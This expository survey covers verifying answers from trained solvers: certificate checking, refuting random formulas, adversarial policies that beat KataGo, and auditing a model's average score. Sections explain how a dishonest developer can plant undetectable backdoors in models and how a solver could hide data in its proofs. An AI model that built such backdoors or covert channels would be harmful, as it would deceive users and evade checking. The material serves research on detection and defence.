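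One of their applications is the knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10. Item A has value 60 and weight 5, item B has value 50 and weight 5, and item C has value 18 and weight 6. The model predicts that C can be removed, and sends V the solution {A, B}, worth 110, along with a price of 10 per unit of weight. At this price, A is worth 10 more than its weight costs, B is worth exactly what its weight costs, and C is worth 42 less. Any selection that includes C is therefore worth at most 10·10 + 10 − 42 = 68. V computes this bound and removes C because 68 is below 110. If the model wrongly predicts that A can be removed, the same calculation gives a bound of 110, and V rejects the certificate because the bound isn't below the solution's value.

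Valid certificates can still conflict. Suppose there is room for only one of two identical items. A certificate may correctly justify removing either one because the other remains, but removing both would eliminate every best solution. Li and Hai therefore apply such certificates one at a time and check each against the problem left by earlier removals.

Their main guarantee concerns minimisation problems. Suppose the removals raise the lowest possible cost by a factor of at most ρ, the reduced problem's solver is within a factor b of optimal, and the fallback is within a factor a. The final cost is then at most

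max(ρ·b, a) times the optimum.

The quality of the predictions doesn't appear in this bound. If ρ·b is at most a, the method's guarantee is no worse than its fallback's. Li and Hai describe the method itself as never worse than its fallback, but this isn't necessarily true of each solution. With a = 2 and ρ·b = 1.5, the fallback might find the optimum on an instance where the reduced problem yields a solution whose value is 50% above it. This cannot happen if the removals preserve an optimum and the reduced problem is solved exactly.

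Li and Hai also prove that the bound holds however many certificates are wrong, since wrong ones only reduce how much the program can remove. They report that tests with deliberately corrupted certificates confirmed this. Because the bound is a theorem, such tests mainly check whether the program implements V correctly. Another experiment ran trained predictors on inputs unlike their training data. Removing parts without verification lost up to 26% of the optimum, while the same predictions with verification lost nothing.

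Checking can also reduce the number of sample problems a builder needs to tune such a system. Without checking, a rare bad removal can make the cost up to R times higher, and a small sample will probably miss it. Li and Hai show that the number of samples needed to choose settings within ε of the best then grows at least in proportion to R/ε². With checking, the loss is bounded and the number doesn't depend on R. For R = 1,000, a builder who skips the check may need about a thousand times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

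### Refuting random formulas

Theorists have studied errorless algorithms most closely on random formulas. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three of n variables, some of them negated, and the clauses are picked independently. With few clauses, most formulas are satisfiable. In experiments, the switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas occurs at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and well above this ratio nearly all formulas are unsatisfiable.

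Above the switch, a program that always outputs "unsatisfiable" is almost always right, so it is a heuristic algorithm with a tiny δ. But it proves nothing, and it is wrong on every satisfiable formula. A refutation algorithm, the errorless version, outputs "unsatisfiable" only when it has found a certificate, so it never does so for a satisfiable formula, even one that an adversary wrote. It succeeds on most random formulas with enough clauses. Its soundness holds for every input, like a verifier's, and its success rate is an average over μ, like a trained solver's.

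Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a simple refutation algorithm for formulas with very many clauses. In a random formula with 1,000 variables and a million three-literal clauses, about 1,500 clauses contain the negation of the first variable, x₁. If x₁ is true, each of these clauses must be satisfied by one of its other two literals. An efficient algorithm can decide whether a formula with two literals per clause is satisfiable, and 1,500 random clauses of this kind on 999 variables are usually contradictory, so x₁ can't be true. The same test on the clauses containing x₁ itself usually shows that x₁ can't be false either, which proves the formula unsatisfiable. If either test finds no contradiction, the algorithm outputs "don't know".

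More elaborate methods need fewer clauses. One turns a formula into a graph in which any satisfying assignment would give a large set of vertices with no edges between them. It can then use the eigenvalues of a matrix describing the graph to prove that no such set exists. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) collects the best known results. The table combines them with the figures above, leaving out constant factors in the last three rows.

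| Number of clauses | For n = 1,000 | What is known about most random formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 4.26n | 4,260 | unsatisfiable beyond about this point |
| n^1.4 | about 16,000 | short certificates exist |
| n^1.5 | about 32,000 | an efficient algorithm finds certificates |
| n² | 1,000,000 | splitting on one variable is enough |

Between n^1.4 and n^1.5 clauses, most formulas have short certificates, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. A trained solver might conceivably learn to find some, which V could check. With fewer clauses, researchers don't know whether most formulas even have short certificates, so a builder doesn't know what proofs to train a solver to produce.

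If V accepts a solver's proofs on most random formulas, that solver is a refutation algorithm, so any limit on refutation also applies to trained solvers. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can refute most random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable, however large that number is. If he is right, an efficient solver cannot have high verifiability on large formulas of this kind, even though it can be correct on nearly all of them by giving the same answer every time. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so it doesn't rule out success at n = 1,000.

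Falling back on an exact solver doesn't avoid the problem. Most satisfiability programs reason by resolution, a rule that combines clauses such as (a or b) and (not a or c) into (b or c). Bogdanov and Trevisan cite a proof that most random formulas with at most n^(1.5 − ε) clauses, for any fixed ε > 0, need exponentially long resolution proofs. Lower bounds are also known for some stronger methods, but they don't apply to every efficient algorithm, as Li and colleagues caution about one family of these methods.

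### Limits on covering every input

For one distribution of inputs, a low enough error rate guarantees that a solver errs on only finitely many inputs. This distribution gives each string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that, for an efficient algorithm, an error probability of at most 1/n³ on inputs of length n is low enough. Suppose the algorithm erred on some input of length n. A short program could find the first such input by trying them all, so this input would have a small K(x). Its probability would then be well above 1/n³ once n is large, which contradicts the assumed error rate. K(x) is uncomputable, so a builder cannot use this distribution as a practical test set.

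For ordinary distributions, the builder would need a program that solves any given input by calling the solver on other inputs. Such programs exist for some problems, many of them algebraic. For NP-complete problems such as satisfiability, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in 2003 that no program that chooses all its calls in advance can work with every solver that is good on average, unless every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate that a verifier can check with some fixed advice for each input length. Most theorists doubt that all unsatisfiable formulas have such certificates. The proof treats the program as a verifier and the solver as a prover, and shows that a prover could use the program to demonstrate that a formula is unsatisfiable, which would yield the certificates. The result does not rule out programs that choose later calls based on earlier answers or that examine the solver's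 code.

*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader version of the question. The polynomial hierarchy is a family of problems that contains NP and also harder-looking problems, such as deciding whether a circuit is the smallest that computes its function. Suppose every problem in the hierarchy has an efficient errorless algorithm for every distribution that an efficient program can sample. The question is whether every problem in the hierarchy then has an efficient algorithm for all inputs. In the best known result, Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2021 that, under this assumption, each problem has an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) on all inputs. Ignoring the constant, the exponent for n = 1,000 is about 100 instead of 1,000, but the algorithm is still far too slow to run.

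Goldberg and colleagues prove that the question is equivalent to one about compression. The task is to decide whether a program within a given length limit can print a given string within t steps. The programs may use random bits and look up answers to problems in the hierarchy. In the easier version, the algorithm has to recognise a string as incompressible only if slightly longer programs also fail to print it in a time polynomial in t, such as t². In the harder version, those longer programs can run only for t steps plus a polynomial in the string's length n. With n = 1,000 and t = 10⁹, for example, the easier version might allow 10¹⁸ steps and the harder one 1.001 × 10⁹. Efficiency on average implies efficiency on every input exactly when an efficient algorithm for the easier version would guarantee one for the harder version.

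They don't prove that it would, but they show that a proof cannot rely only on arguments that would still work if every program could consult the same arbitrary oracle. This rules out many standard techniques.

Even a positive answer would do little for someone building a single solver, because it would assume efficient errorless algorithms for every problem in the hierarchy and every samplable distribution. The builder has only a good score on one problem and one μ. For a problem like the GCD, a fast exact algorithm can already cover every input, but for an NP-complete problem, the known ways to do so can take exponential time.

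Goldberg and colleagues also cite a result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma. If NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithms that work on every input, then for each efficient algorithm, some efficient program can generate inputs on which the algorithm often fails. This program may depend on the algorithm, so training the solver on those inputs produces a new solver that has its own distribution of hard inputs.

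## Testing the solver on inputs chosen to make it fail

An attacker can usually find inputs on which a particular trained solver fails by running the solver on random inputs and keeping those whose answers V rejects, without a special program to generate them.

### What an attacker can and cannot do

Amit and colleagues' best GCD solver proved 96% of its answers on random pairs from μ. Suppose it always outputs its most probable token, so that it either always succeeds or always fails on each pair. An attacker who draws pairs from μ then finds a failing one after 25 draws on average, and can send it repeatedly. V rejects every answer to those repeated queries, while the solver's verifiability over μ is still 96%. The bounds for ordinary distribution shift don't help, because a pair that is rare under μ now makes up all the queries.

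The attack mainly makes the user wait longer. In the earlier example, the network needs 1 second and the exact fallback needs 60. With 96% verifiability, the average time per input is 1 + 0.04·60 = 3.4 seconds. The average rises to 61 seconds if all the queries are hostile, and to about 9.2 seconds if a tenth of them are. An attacker who also knows which inputs are slow for the exact solver can cause longer delays. A builder who expects hostile users therefore has to provide enough capacity for the fallback or limit how many queries each user can send.

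The attacker cannot make the verifier accept a wrong answer with probability above s, because soundness guarantees that bound on every input. The GCD verifier has s = 0, so it never accepts a wrong answer. A verifier with s = 2⁻²³ accepts at most 0.12 wrong answers on average over a million queries chosen by the attacker.

The attacker can, however, raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The bound s(1 − α)/β on this share uses averages over μ, so it need not hold for inputs the attacker chooses. If the solver is always wrong on those inputs, every answer accepted for them is wrong, even if few are accepted. Users who face hostile inputs should therefore choose s small enough that accepting even one wrong answer is unlikely over the number of queries they expect.

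Without a verifier, the same solver would give the user a wrong answer to every hostile query, with no sign that anything had changed. The attacker would have slightly more work, because recognising the failures without V's rejections requires someone who knows the right answers.

### Superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go show how far apart average and worst-case performance can be. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these studies took place, picks its moves with a neural network and a tree search, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move. KataGo plays far better than any human, but it doesn't prove that its moves are good.

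Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attackers had to be able to run the network but didn't need its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search. It could use only legal moves to reach positions that KataGo played badly, whereas someone attacking a solver can send it any input.

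The first adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, which ended the game. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule to stop KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at 10 million visits.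 Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using such ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The adversary's win rate fell, and it won none of 50 games against one later version at 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

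Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments.

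| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | giving KataGo a chance to sacrifice two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
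| Nine rounds of training | ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. But the separately trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. The new rings look much like the old ones to people, who can stop them just as easily. More search made some attacks much weaker, and this adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4%, but other attacks still worked at 65,536 visits.

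Tseng and colleagues found that resisting a fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Over their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence. A builder who tests a solver only on known hostile inputs learns little about how it will handle the next attack, so the test should include an attacker trained against the final version.

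Later methods look for failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for game situations that a program handles badly, without training an adversary or computing gradients.

Parts of Go also allow proofs. A life-and-death problem is to determine whether a group of stones can avoid capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines programs that answer with a solution tree, which contains a winning reply to every move the opponent might make. An opponent therefore can't beat a correct tree by playing unusual moves. To keep the search manageable, these programs ignore moves outside a zone around the group, and the result can be wrong if the zone leaves out a move that matters. A solution tree for a whole game of Go would be far too large.

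### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

KataGo's weaknesses arose by accident during training, but a dishonest developer could build one in on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

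Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ one with such a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test T that runs in polynomial time,

| Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1] | is negligible,

meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two theorems of this kind.

- **The test can only query the model.** Any model can carry an undetectable backdoor if secure digital signatures exist. They exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert.
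- **The test sees all the weights and the training data.** Undetectable backdoors exist for two kinds of simple network whose first layer is random. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard in the worst case. For the other, it assumes that finding a large hidden cluster in a random graph is hard on average. The attacker runs the honest training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

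The construction behind the first theorem adds a routine that treats some digits of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine changes the model's output. Finding an input that triggers this change without the key would require forging a signature.

Testing on random inputs will almost certainly miss the backdoor. If one input in 2¹²⁸ has a valid signature, a test on a million random inputs includes one with probability below 10⁻³². Even without cryptography, a model that fails on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass a test on 1,000 random inputs. The theorem shows that choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, as long as the tester's computation is limited and the assumption holds. It doesn't establish how common backdoors are in practice.

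In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that for one of the two constructions that survive inspection of the weights, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. Their own backdoor is different and applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. The trainer keeps secret a vector z for which the network gives almost the same output on x and x + z, for every x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

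No test, however much computation it uses, can distinguish these networks from honest ones with an advantage above roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit is about 1% when the first layer compresses 10,000 to 1. The constraints exclude standard transformers. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2024 construction that covers some language models, but it is far too inefficient to use in practice, and even its honest models must contain scrambled circuits.

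### What checking each answer still prevents

V is sound against every prover, including one with a backdoor. A backdoored GCD solver might claim, on a secret signal, that the GCD of 212 and 159 is 1, but V will reject that answer whatever certificate comes with it. The user doesn't have to know whether the backdoor exists. This protection requires a V that comes from someone other than the solver's supplier, or one that the user has analysed.

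The backdoor can still make V reject answers on inputs the attacker chooses. If several answers are right, it can pick the one the attacker prefers, such as a valid schedule that favours one person. It can also send messages through the proofs. Every pair (1 + 3k, −1 − 4k) is a valid certificate for GCD(212, 159) = 53, so a solver could hide one byte of secret data by choosing k from 0 to 255. V can block this channel by accepting only one prescribed certificate per input, but it would then reject other valid proofs.

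The bank doesn't have this protection, because nobody has a proof system for whether a customer will repay a loan. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider several other defences. The bank could require a proof that the company ran the training correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training. It could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive this. It could average the model's outputs over slightly altered inputs, but this works only if the bank knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

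### Repairing answers without finding the fault

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take another approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. It relies on random self-reduction, in which a program replaces the original input with random inputs and combines their answers into the answer for the original.

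Their introductory example is a program P that should add and subtract modulo n, but is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered independently at random. To compute x + y, pick a random u and use

C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

For n = 1,000, x = 412 and y = 873, the right answer is 285. With u = 650, the inner calls give 412 + 650 = 62 and 873 − 650 = 223, modulo 1,000, and the outer call gives 62 + 223 = 285. This run gives the right answer even if P always gets 412 + 873 wrong, because it never calls P on that pair.

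A single run is less reliable than P itself on a typical input. All three calls are right with probability 0.85³, or 61%, so the run fails up to 39% of the time. A majority vote over runs with different values of u corrects this. Even if all the failed runs agree on the same wrong answer, the vote fails about 22% of the time with 11 runs, 1% with 101 and 0.003% with 301. Random errors can also cluster by chance. For n = 100, more than half the values of u lead to a wrong result on just under 1% of questions, and more runs don't help with those. For n = 1,000 this practically never happens.

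The example fails if an attacker chooses where the errors go. When n = 1,000, P has 2 million possible inputs, but the first call always has the form 412 + u, which covers only 1,000 of them. If the attacker makes P wrong on those 1,000, just 0.05% of the inputs, every run on 412 + 873 starts from a wrong value and the vote is useless.

To withstand placed errors, each query must have the same distribution as a typical input, whatever x is. A method that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published in 1990 achieves this for linear functions. Suppose a model should compute f(x) = 7x modulo 101, and the user knows that f is linear but not that the factor is 7. The user picks a random u and computes

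f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u).

For x = 30 and u = 88, the queries are 118 − 101 = 17 and 88. The model returns 18 and 10, and the difference is 8, which equals 7·30 modulo 101. Each query on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. If the model is wrong on 15% of inputs, it therefore gets each query wrong with probability 15%, wherever the attacker put the errors. A run fails at most 30% of the time, and a vote over 101 runs fails about 0.001% of the time. The model must answer each query without access to the other, since x + u and u together reveal x.

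Voting on a model's answers to randomized queries can fail when those queries aren't typical. To find the GCD of (212, 159), a user could replace it with random pairs that have the same GCD, for example by adding multiples of one number to the other, and take a vote on the answers. These pairs all have GCD 53, while only about 0.02% of uniformly random pairs do. Charton's base-10 models got practically all pairs with GCD 53 wrong, so the vote would confirm the wrong answer.

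### From modular addition to learned models

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to three classes of functions. In each case, the true labels must be close to a function in the class, and the inputs must follow a known distribution, here uniform. The only assumption about the model is good average accuracy, which the user can test.

The first class covers functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity indicates whether an even or odd number of some chosen bits are set. The function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ. If the model is close enough to a τ-heavy function, it must give substantial weight to the same parities, whatever else the attacker has done. A known algorithm finds those parities by querying the model, and the user then estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. These parities and weights form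 a new model that is practically independent of the attacker's choices.

For decision trees of depth log₂ n, this takes polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone takes longer than polynomial time. But it requires a model that is wrong on at most about 1/n² of inputs, which is one in a million for n = 1,000, ignoring constants.

The second class is linear functions of n real numbers on a bounded convex region. The 1990 method doesn't work here because x* − u may lie outside the region. The repair procedure picks two random points on a straight line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniform over the region. It extrapolates linearly from the model's values at these points to x*, and takes the median over many repetitions. The procedure needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas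 learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

Extending the line magnifies small errors, so to get within δ of the right value at x*, the model must be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With n = 100 and δ = 1, it must be within 1/2,000. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version of the method magnifies errors less. A model within about δ/n on most inputs then gives a repaired answer within about δ/n^(1/10), and the attacker can no longer push the average prediction up or down.

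The third class is polynomials of degree d, for which the procedure uses d + 1 points on a line. The magnification is then of order (nd²)^d, or about 700 million for n = 100 and d = 3, leaving out constants.

These classes are very different from loan decisions or language models, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. Their security definition also guarantees only that the repaired answer is essentially the one a clean model would give, which can itself be wrong on some inputs.

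The same idea has since appeared in data privacy. *GPM* (2025) describes a backdoor in the random noise that a system adds to published statistics to protect individuals. The noise looks normal, but someone who knows a secret direction can exploit it. One proposed remedy keeps the length of each noise vector and replaces its direction with a random one. This does no harm if the noise has no backdoor, so the operator can do it without checking for one.

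### Combining self-reduction with a verifier

When the solver gets an input wrong, a verifier can only reject the answer, but self-reduction can produce the right one. It is most useful when the solver always fails on that input, so retrying won't help, or when nobody knows an efficient proof of the answer. However, it needs a problem with suitable algebraic structure and a solver that is accurate enough on random inputs, neither of which a verifier needs to be sound.

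For some problems a builder can use both. Suppose a trained solver multiplies matrices modulo a prime, and an attacker has found a pair A, B on which it always fails. The user picks random matrices R and S and computes

AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS.

The solver computes the four products on the right. Each is a product of two uniformly random matrices, so the attacker's choice of A and B does not affect how often the solver gets any one of them right. Freivalds' test, repeated to make its error probability tiny, then checks the combined result.

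If the solver is right on 96% of uniformly random pairs, all four products are right at least 84% of the time. The user tries again with new random matrices after each rejection, so the probability that five attempts all fail is at most 0.16⁵, or about 0.01%. Without self-reduction, the solver would never produce an accepted answer for this pair. Each attempt requires four products instead of one, plus some additions.

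The check also makes self-reduction work with weaker solvers. A majority vote needs more than half of the runs to be right, but with a check, one right run is enough. If the solver is right on only 80% of random pairs, each run is guaranteed only a 20% chance of success, which is too low for a majority vote. With a check, the probability that 50 runs all fail is at most 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.001%.

*Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) also uses checks inside the reduction. Its procedure multiplies a matrix by a vector by splitting the vector into two parts and testing the claimed product for each. The test never rejects a correct product. When the test rejects a part's product, the procedure splits that part again. It stops splitting when both halves pass, and adds their products, or when it reaches a single entry, whose product it computes directly. Each failure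 therefore produces a newly certified product that the procedure can use in later corrections.

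## Proving an average score to someone who distrusts the model's owner

The GCD verifier checks answers one at a time, so it can't check a claim about the solver as a whole, such as "this model is right on 95% of inputs from μ". Buyers and regulators may want proof of such a claim, and the model's owner gains if they believe it. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a seller who supposedly collects good data and trains a good model on it, then offers the model to a buyer.

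The owner can prove the model's score through an interactive proof, with the buyer or an auditor as verifier. Let σ be the average score over μ that the owner claims. The proof is sound if, except with small probability, no owner, however dishonest, can get σ accepted when the true average differs from it by more than a stated margin.

| | Proving one answer | Proving an average score |
|---|---|---|
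| Claim | y is a correct answer to x | the model is right on about 95% of inputs from μ |
| Prover | usually the solver, for each answer | the owner, for each version of the model |
| The verifier needs | x, y and a proof | fresh inputs from μ and a way to mark some answers |
| A user with one input learns | that a wrong answer would pass with probability at most s | how often the model is right on average |
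| If someone changes the model or μ | the verifier remains sound | the owner needs a new proof |

Such a proof would only confirm the 90% Bob had already read about, so it would not help him decide whether to believe the answer 42. A model with a true score of 95% can also contain a hidden backdoor. However, the method works even for tasks where nobody knows how to prove that an individual answer is correct, as long as somebody can mark answers as right or wrong.

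### Marking a random sample

The auditor can check the score without the owner's help. Once the owner has fixed the model, the auditor draws n fresh inputs from μ, runs the model on them and marks the answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of right answers misses the true score by more than t with probability at most

2·e^(−2nt²).

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the auditor needs n = ln 40/(2·0.01²), or about 18,445 inputs. If the auditor already knows that the score is close to 95%, about 1,825 are enough, because marks vary less when nearly all of them are "right". The test is sound because the owner can't influence the sample. An owner who knew the inputs beforehand could train the model on them.

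For the GCD, Euclid's algorithm can mark the answers with very little computation, so nobody needs a cleverer method. But if an expert needs ten minutes to mark each answer, marking 18,445 answers takes more than 3,000 hours. Some answers take far more work to mark. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives the example of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction often means synthesising and purifying the proteins and then imaging them with an electron microscope. Each new auditor would have to repeat all this work.

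### Letting the owner mark the answers

The owner usually has more resources than the auditor, but also benefits from a good result. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) therefore have the owner do most of the marking. The auditor should accept if the true score is within ε_c of the claimed score σ, and reject if it is more than ε_f away. The proofs guarantee nothing for scores in between. The gap g = ε_f − ε_c determines how much work the proof takes.

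Suppose the owner claims 95%, with ε_c = 1 point and ε_f = 2 points, so g is 1 point. The simplest version has four steps.

1. The auditor draws m = 8·ln(2/δ)/g² fresh inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and returns a mark for each answer.
3. The auditor rejects if the average mark is more than ε_c + g/2 from σ, here 1.5 points.
4. The auditor picks some of the marks at random, evaluates those answers independently, and rejects if any mark is false.

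With δ = 2.5%, m is about 351,000. Suppose the model's true score is below 93%. With probability at least 97.5%, its actual score on the sample is within 0.25 percentage points of its true score, and so below 93.25%. To pass step 3, the owner must report at least 93.5%, so more than 0.25% of the marks must be false. The owner doesn't know which marks the auditor will check, and 1,474 random checks miss all the false ones with probability at most 2.5%. Adding the two 2.5% probabilities gives a soundness error of at most 5%.

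An auditor working alone, with the same gap and total error, would have to estimate the score to within half a point, which takes about 74,000 marked answers by Hoeffding's inequality. The owner's help cuts the auditor's marking by a factor of 50, but with these constants the auditor has to collect nearly five times as many inputs. The method is useful when inputs are easy to collect and marking takes a lot of work.

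Couteau and colleagues also give versions with shorter messages, but no protocol can avoid the large sample. Suppose the same model scores 94% on one population of users and 92% on another. A dishonest owner can send whatever an honest owner would send for the first population, so only the auditor's own inputs can reveal that they come from the second. Telling the two populations apart takes a number of inputs proportional to 1/g². This argument fails for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, 300 inputs are enough to distinguish a model that never errs from one that errs more than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence.

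### Why an honest owner can fail

The GCD verifier accepts every honest proof, but in the protocol above, an honest owner fails if the sample happens to contain unusually many of the model's mistakes. Couteau and colleagues prove that every protocol of this kind has some risk of failing an honest owner, unless the owner and auditor together evaluate a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

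Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, the claimed score is 95%, and the owner and auditor together look at only 40,000 of the inputs. If a model is wrong on every input and its owner follows the honest procedure, soundness requires the auditor to reject in at least some runs. In one such run, the two parties see 40,000 wrong answers. A second model gives the same wrong answers on those 40,000 inputs, is wrong on 10,000 others, and is right on the rest, so its score is exactly 95%. If its owner also follows the honest procedure and both parties make the same random choices as in that run, they see the same 40,000 wrong answers, and the auditor rejects an honest owner's true claim.

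This particular accident is extremely unlikely, but a protocol with perfect completeness would have to rule it out. An owner can avoid the problem by evaluating all million inputs, as in earlier protocols with perfect completeness. Otherwise, the owner can make the risk small but not zero. Lowering δ from 2.5% to one in a million multiplies the sample in step 1 by about 3.3.

### When the owner and auditor judge differently

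Step 4 assumes that two honest people give an answer the same mark. This is reasonable for arithmetic but not for judging whether a reply is harmful or useful. If the owner's and the auditor's judges disagree on 2% of answers, an auditor who rejects at the first mismatch will reject nearly every honest owner.

Couteau and colleagues allow for disagreement between the judges by counting mismatches. If the judges disagree on at most a share κ of answers, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ, so with κ = 2%, g must exceed four points. For g = 10 points, an honest owner produces mismatches in about 2% of the checks and a false claim produces them in about 8% or more, so the auditor sets the limit at 5%. Both parties need roughly 2.8 times as many evaluations as they would if the judges always agreed. The protocol assumes the bound on κ but doesn't check it.

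### Generated inputs and shared audits

Sampling takes the auditor less work if a public program generates the inputs from random numbers. The auditor sends a short seed that determines a large sample, instead of collecting and sending the sample itself, and generates only the inputs chosen for checking.

Several auditors can also share one sample. The parties first fix the model, the generator and the marking rules. A later public event, such as a lottery draw, determines the random numbers, so the owner can't prepare for them. The owner runs the model on the sample once, and each auditor checks a small random selection of the marks. Covering 100 claims about the model instead of one raises the sample size only from about 351,000 to 719,000, because the size grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. Each auditor must still keep the choice of checks secret until the owner has sent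 the marks.

For the GCD, a program that draws log-uniform pairs samples from μ itself, but a generator only approximates the questions real users ask. As with verifiability, the score can shift by up to the total variation distance τ between the generated and the real inputs. Scores for small groups can be off by much more. For a group that makes up at least a share β of the generated inputs, Couteau and colleagues give a bound of 2τ/(β − τ), which is 50 percentage points when τ = 1% and β = 5%. The protocol doesn't measure τ, so somebody has to justify its value separately.

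### Whether a better model was possible

A buyer may also want to know whether 85% is close to the best anyone can do with that type of model. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) addresses this question with PAC verification, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples.

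Let H be a class of functions, and let D be an unknown distribution of inputs with their labels. The loss L(h) is the probability that h gives the wrong label to a random input from D, and L(H) is the smallest loss that functions in H can achieve. The verifier talks to a prover and ends by outputting a function h or rejecting. For chosen ε and δ,

- with the honest prover, the verifier outputs an h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ;
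- with any prover, the verifier outputs an h with L(h) > L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

Both the verifier and the honest prover must be efficient. A weaker version replaces L(H) by α·L(H), with α above 1.

If the verifier knows that some function in H makes no errors, the prover only has to propose a function h, and the verifier can estimate its loss from about 1/ε² random examples. Unlike the number of examples needed for learning, this number doesn't depend on how complicated H is. If the verifier doesn't know that such a function exists, the prover also has to show that no function in H does much better than h.

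For example, suppose a bank approves loans above some credit score, so H contains one function for each possible cut-off. Suppose also that 10% of applicants have scores below 600 and would repay, while another 10% have scores of 700 or more and would default. Any cut-off of 600 or above refuses the whole first group, and any lower cut-off approves the whole second group, so every cut-off errs on at least 10% of applicants. If the seller's cut-off errs on 12%, no other cut-off can have an error rate more than two percentage points lower. To prove this, the seller only has to name the two groups, and the bank can estimate their sizes from a random sample.

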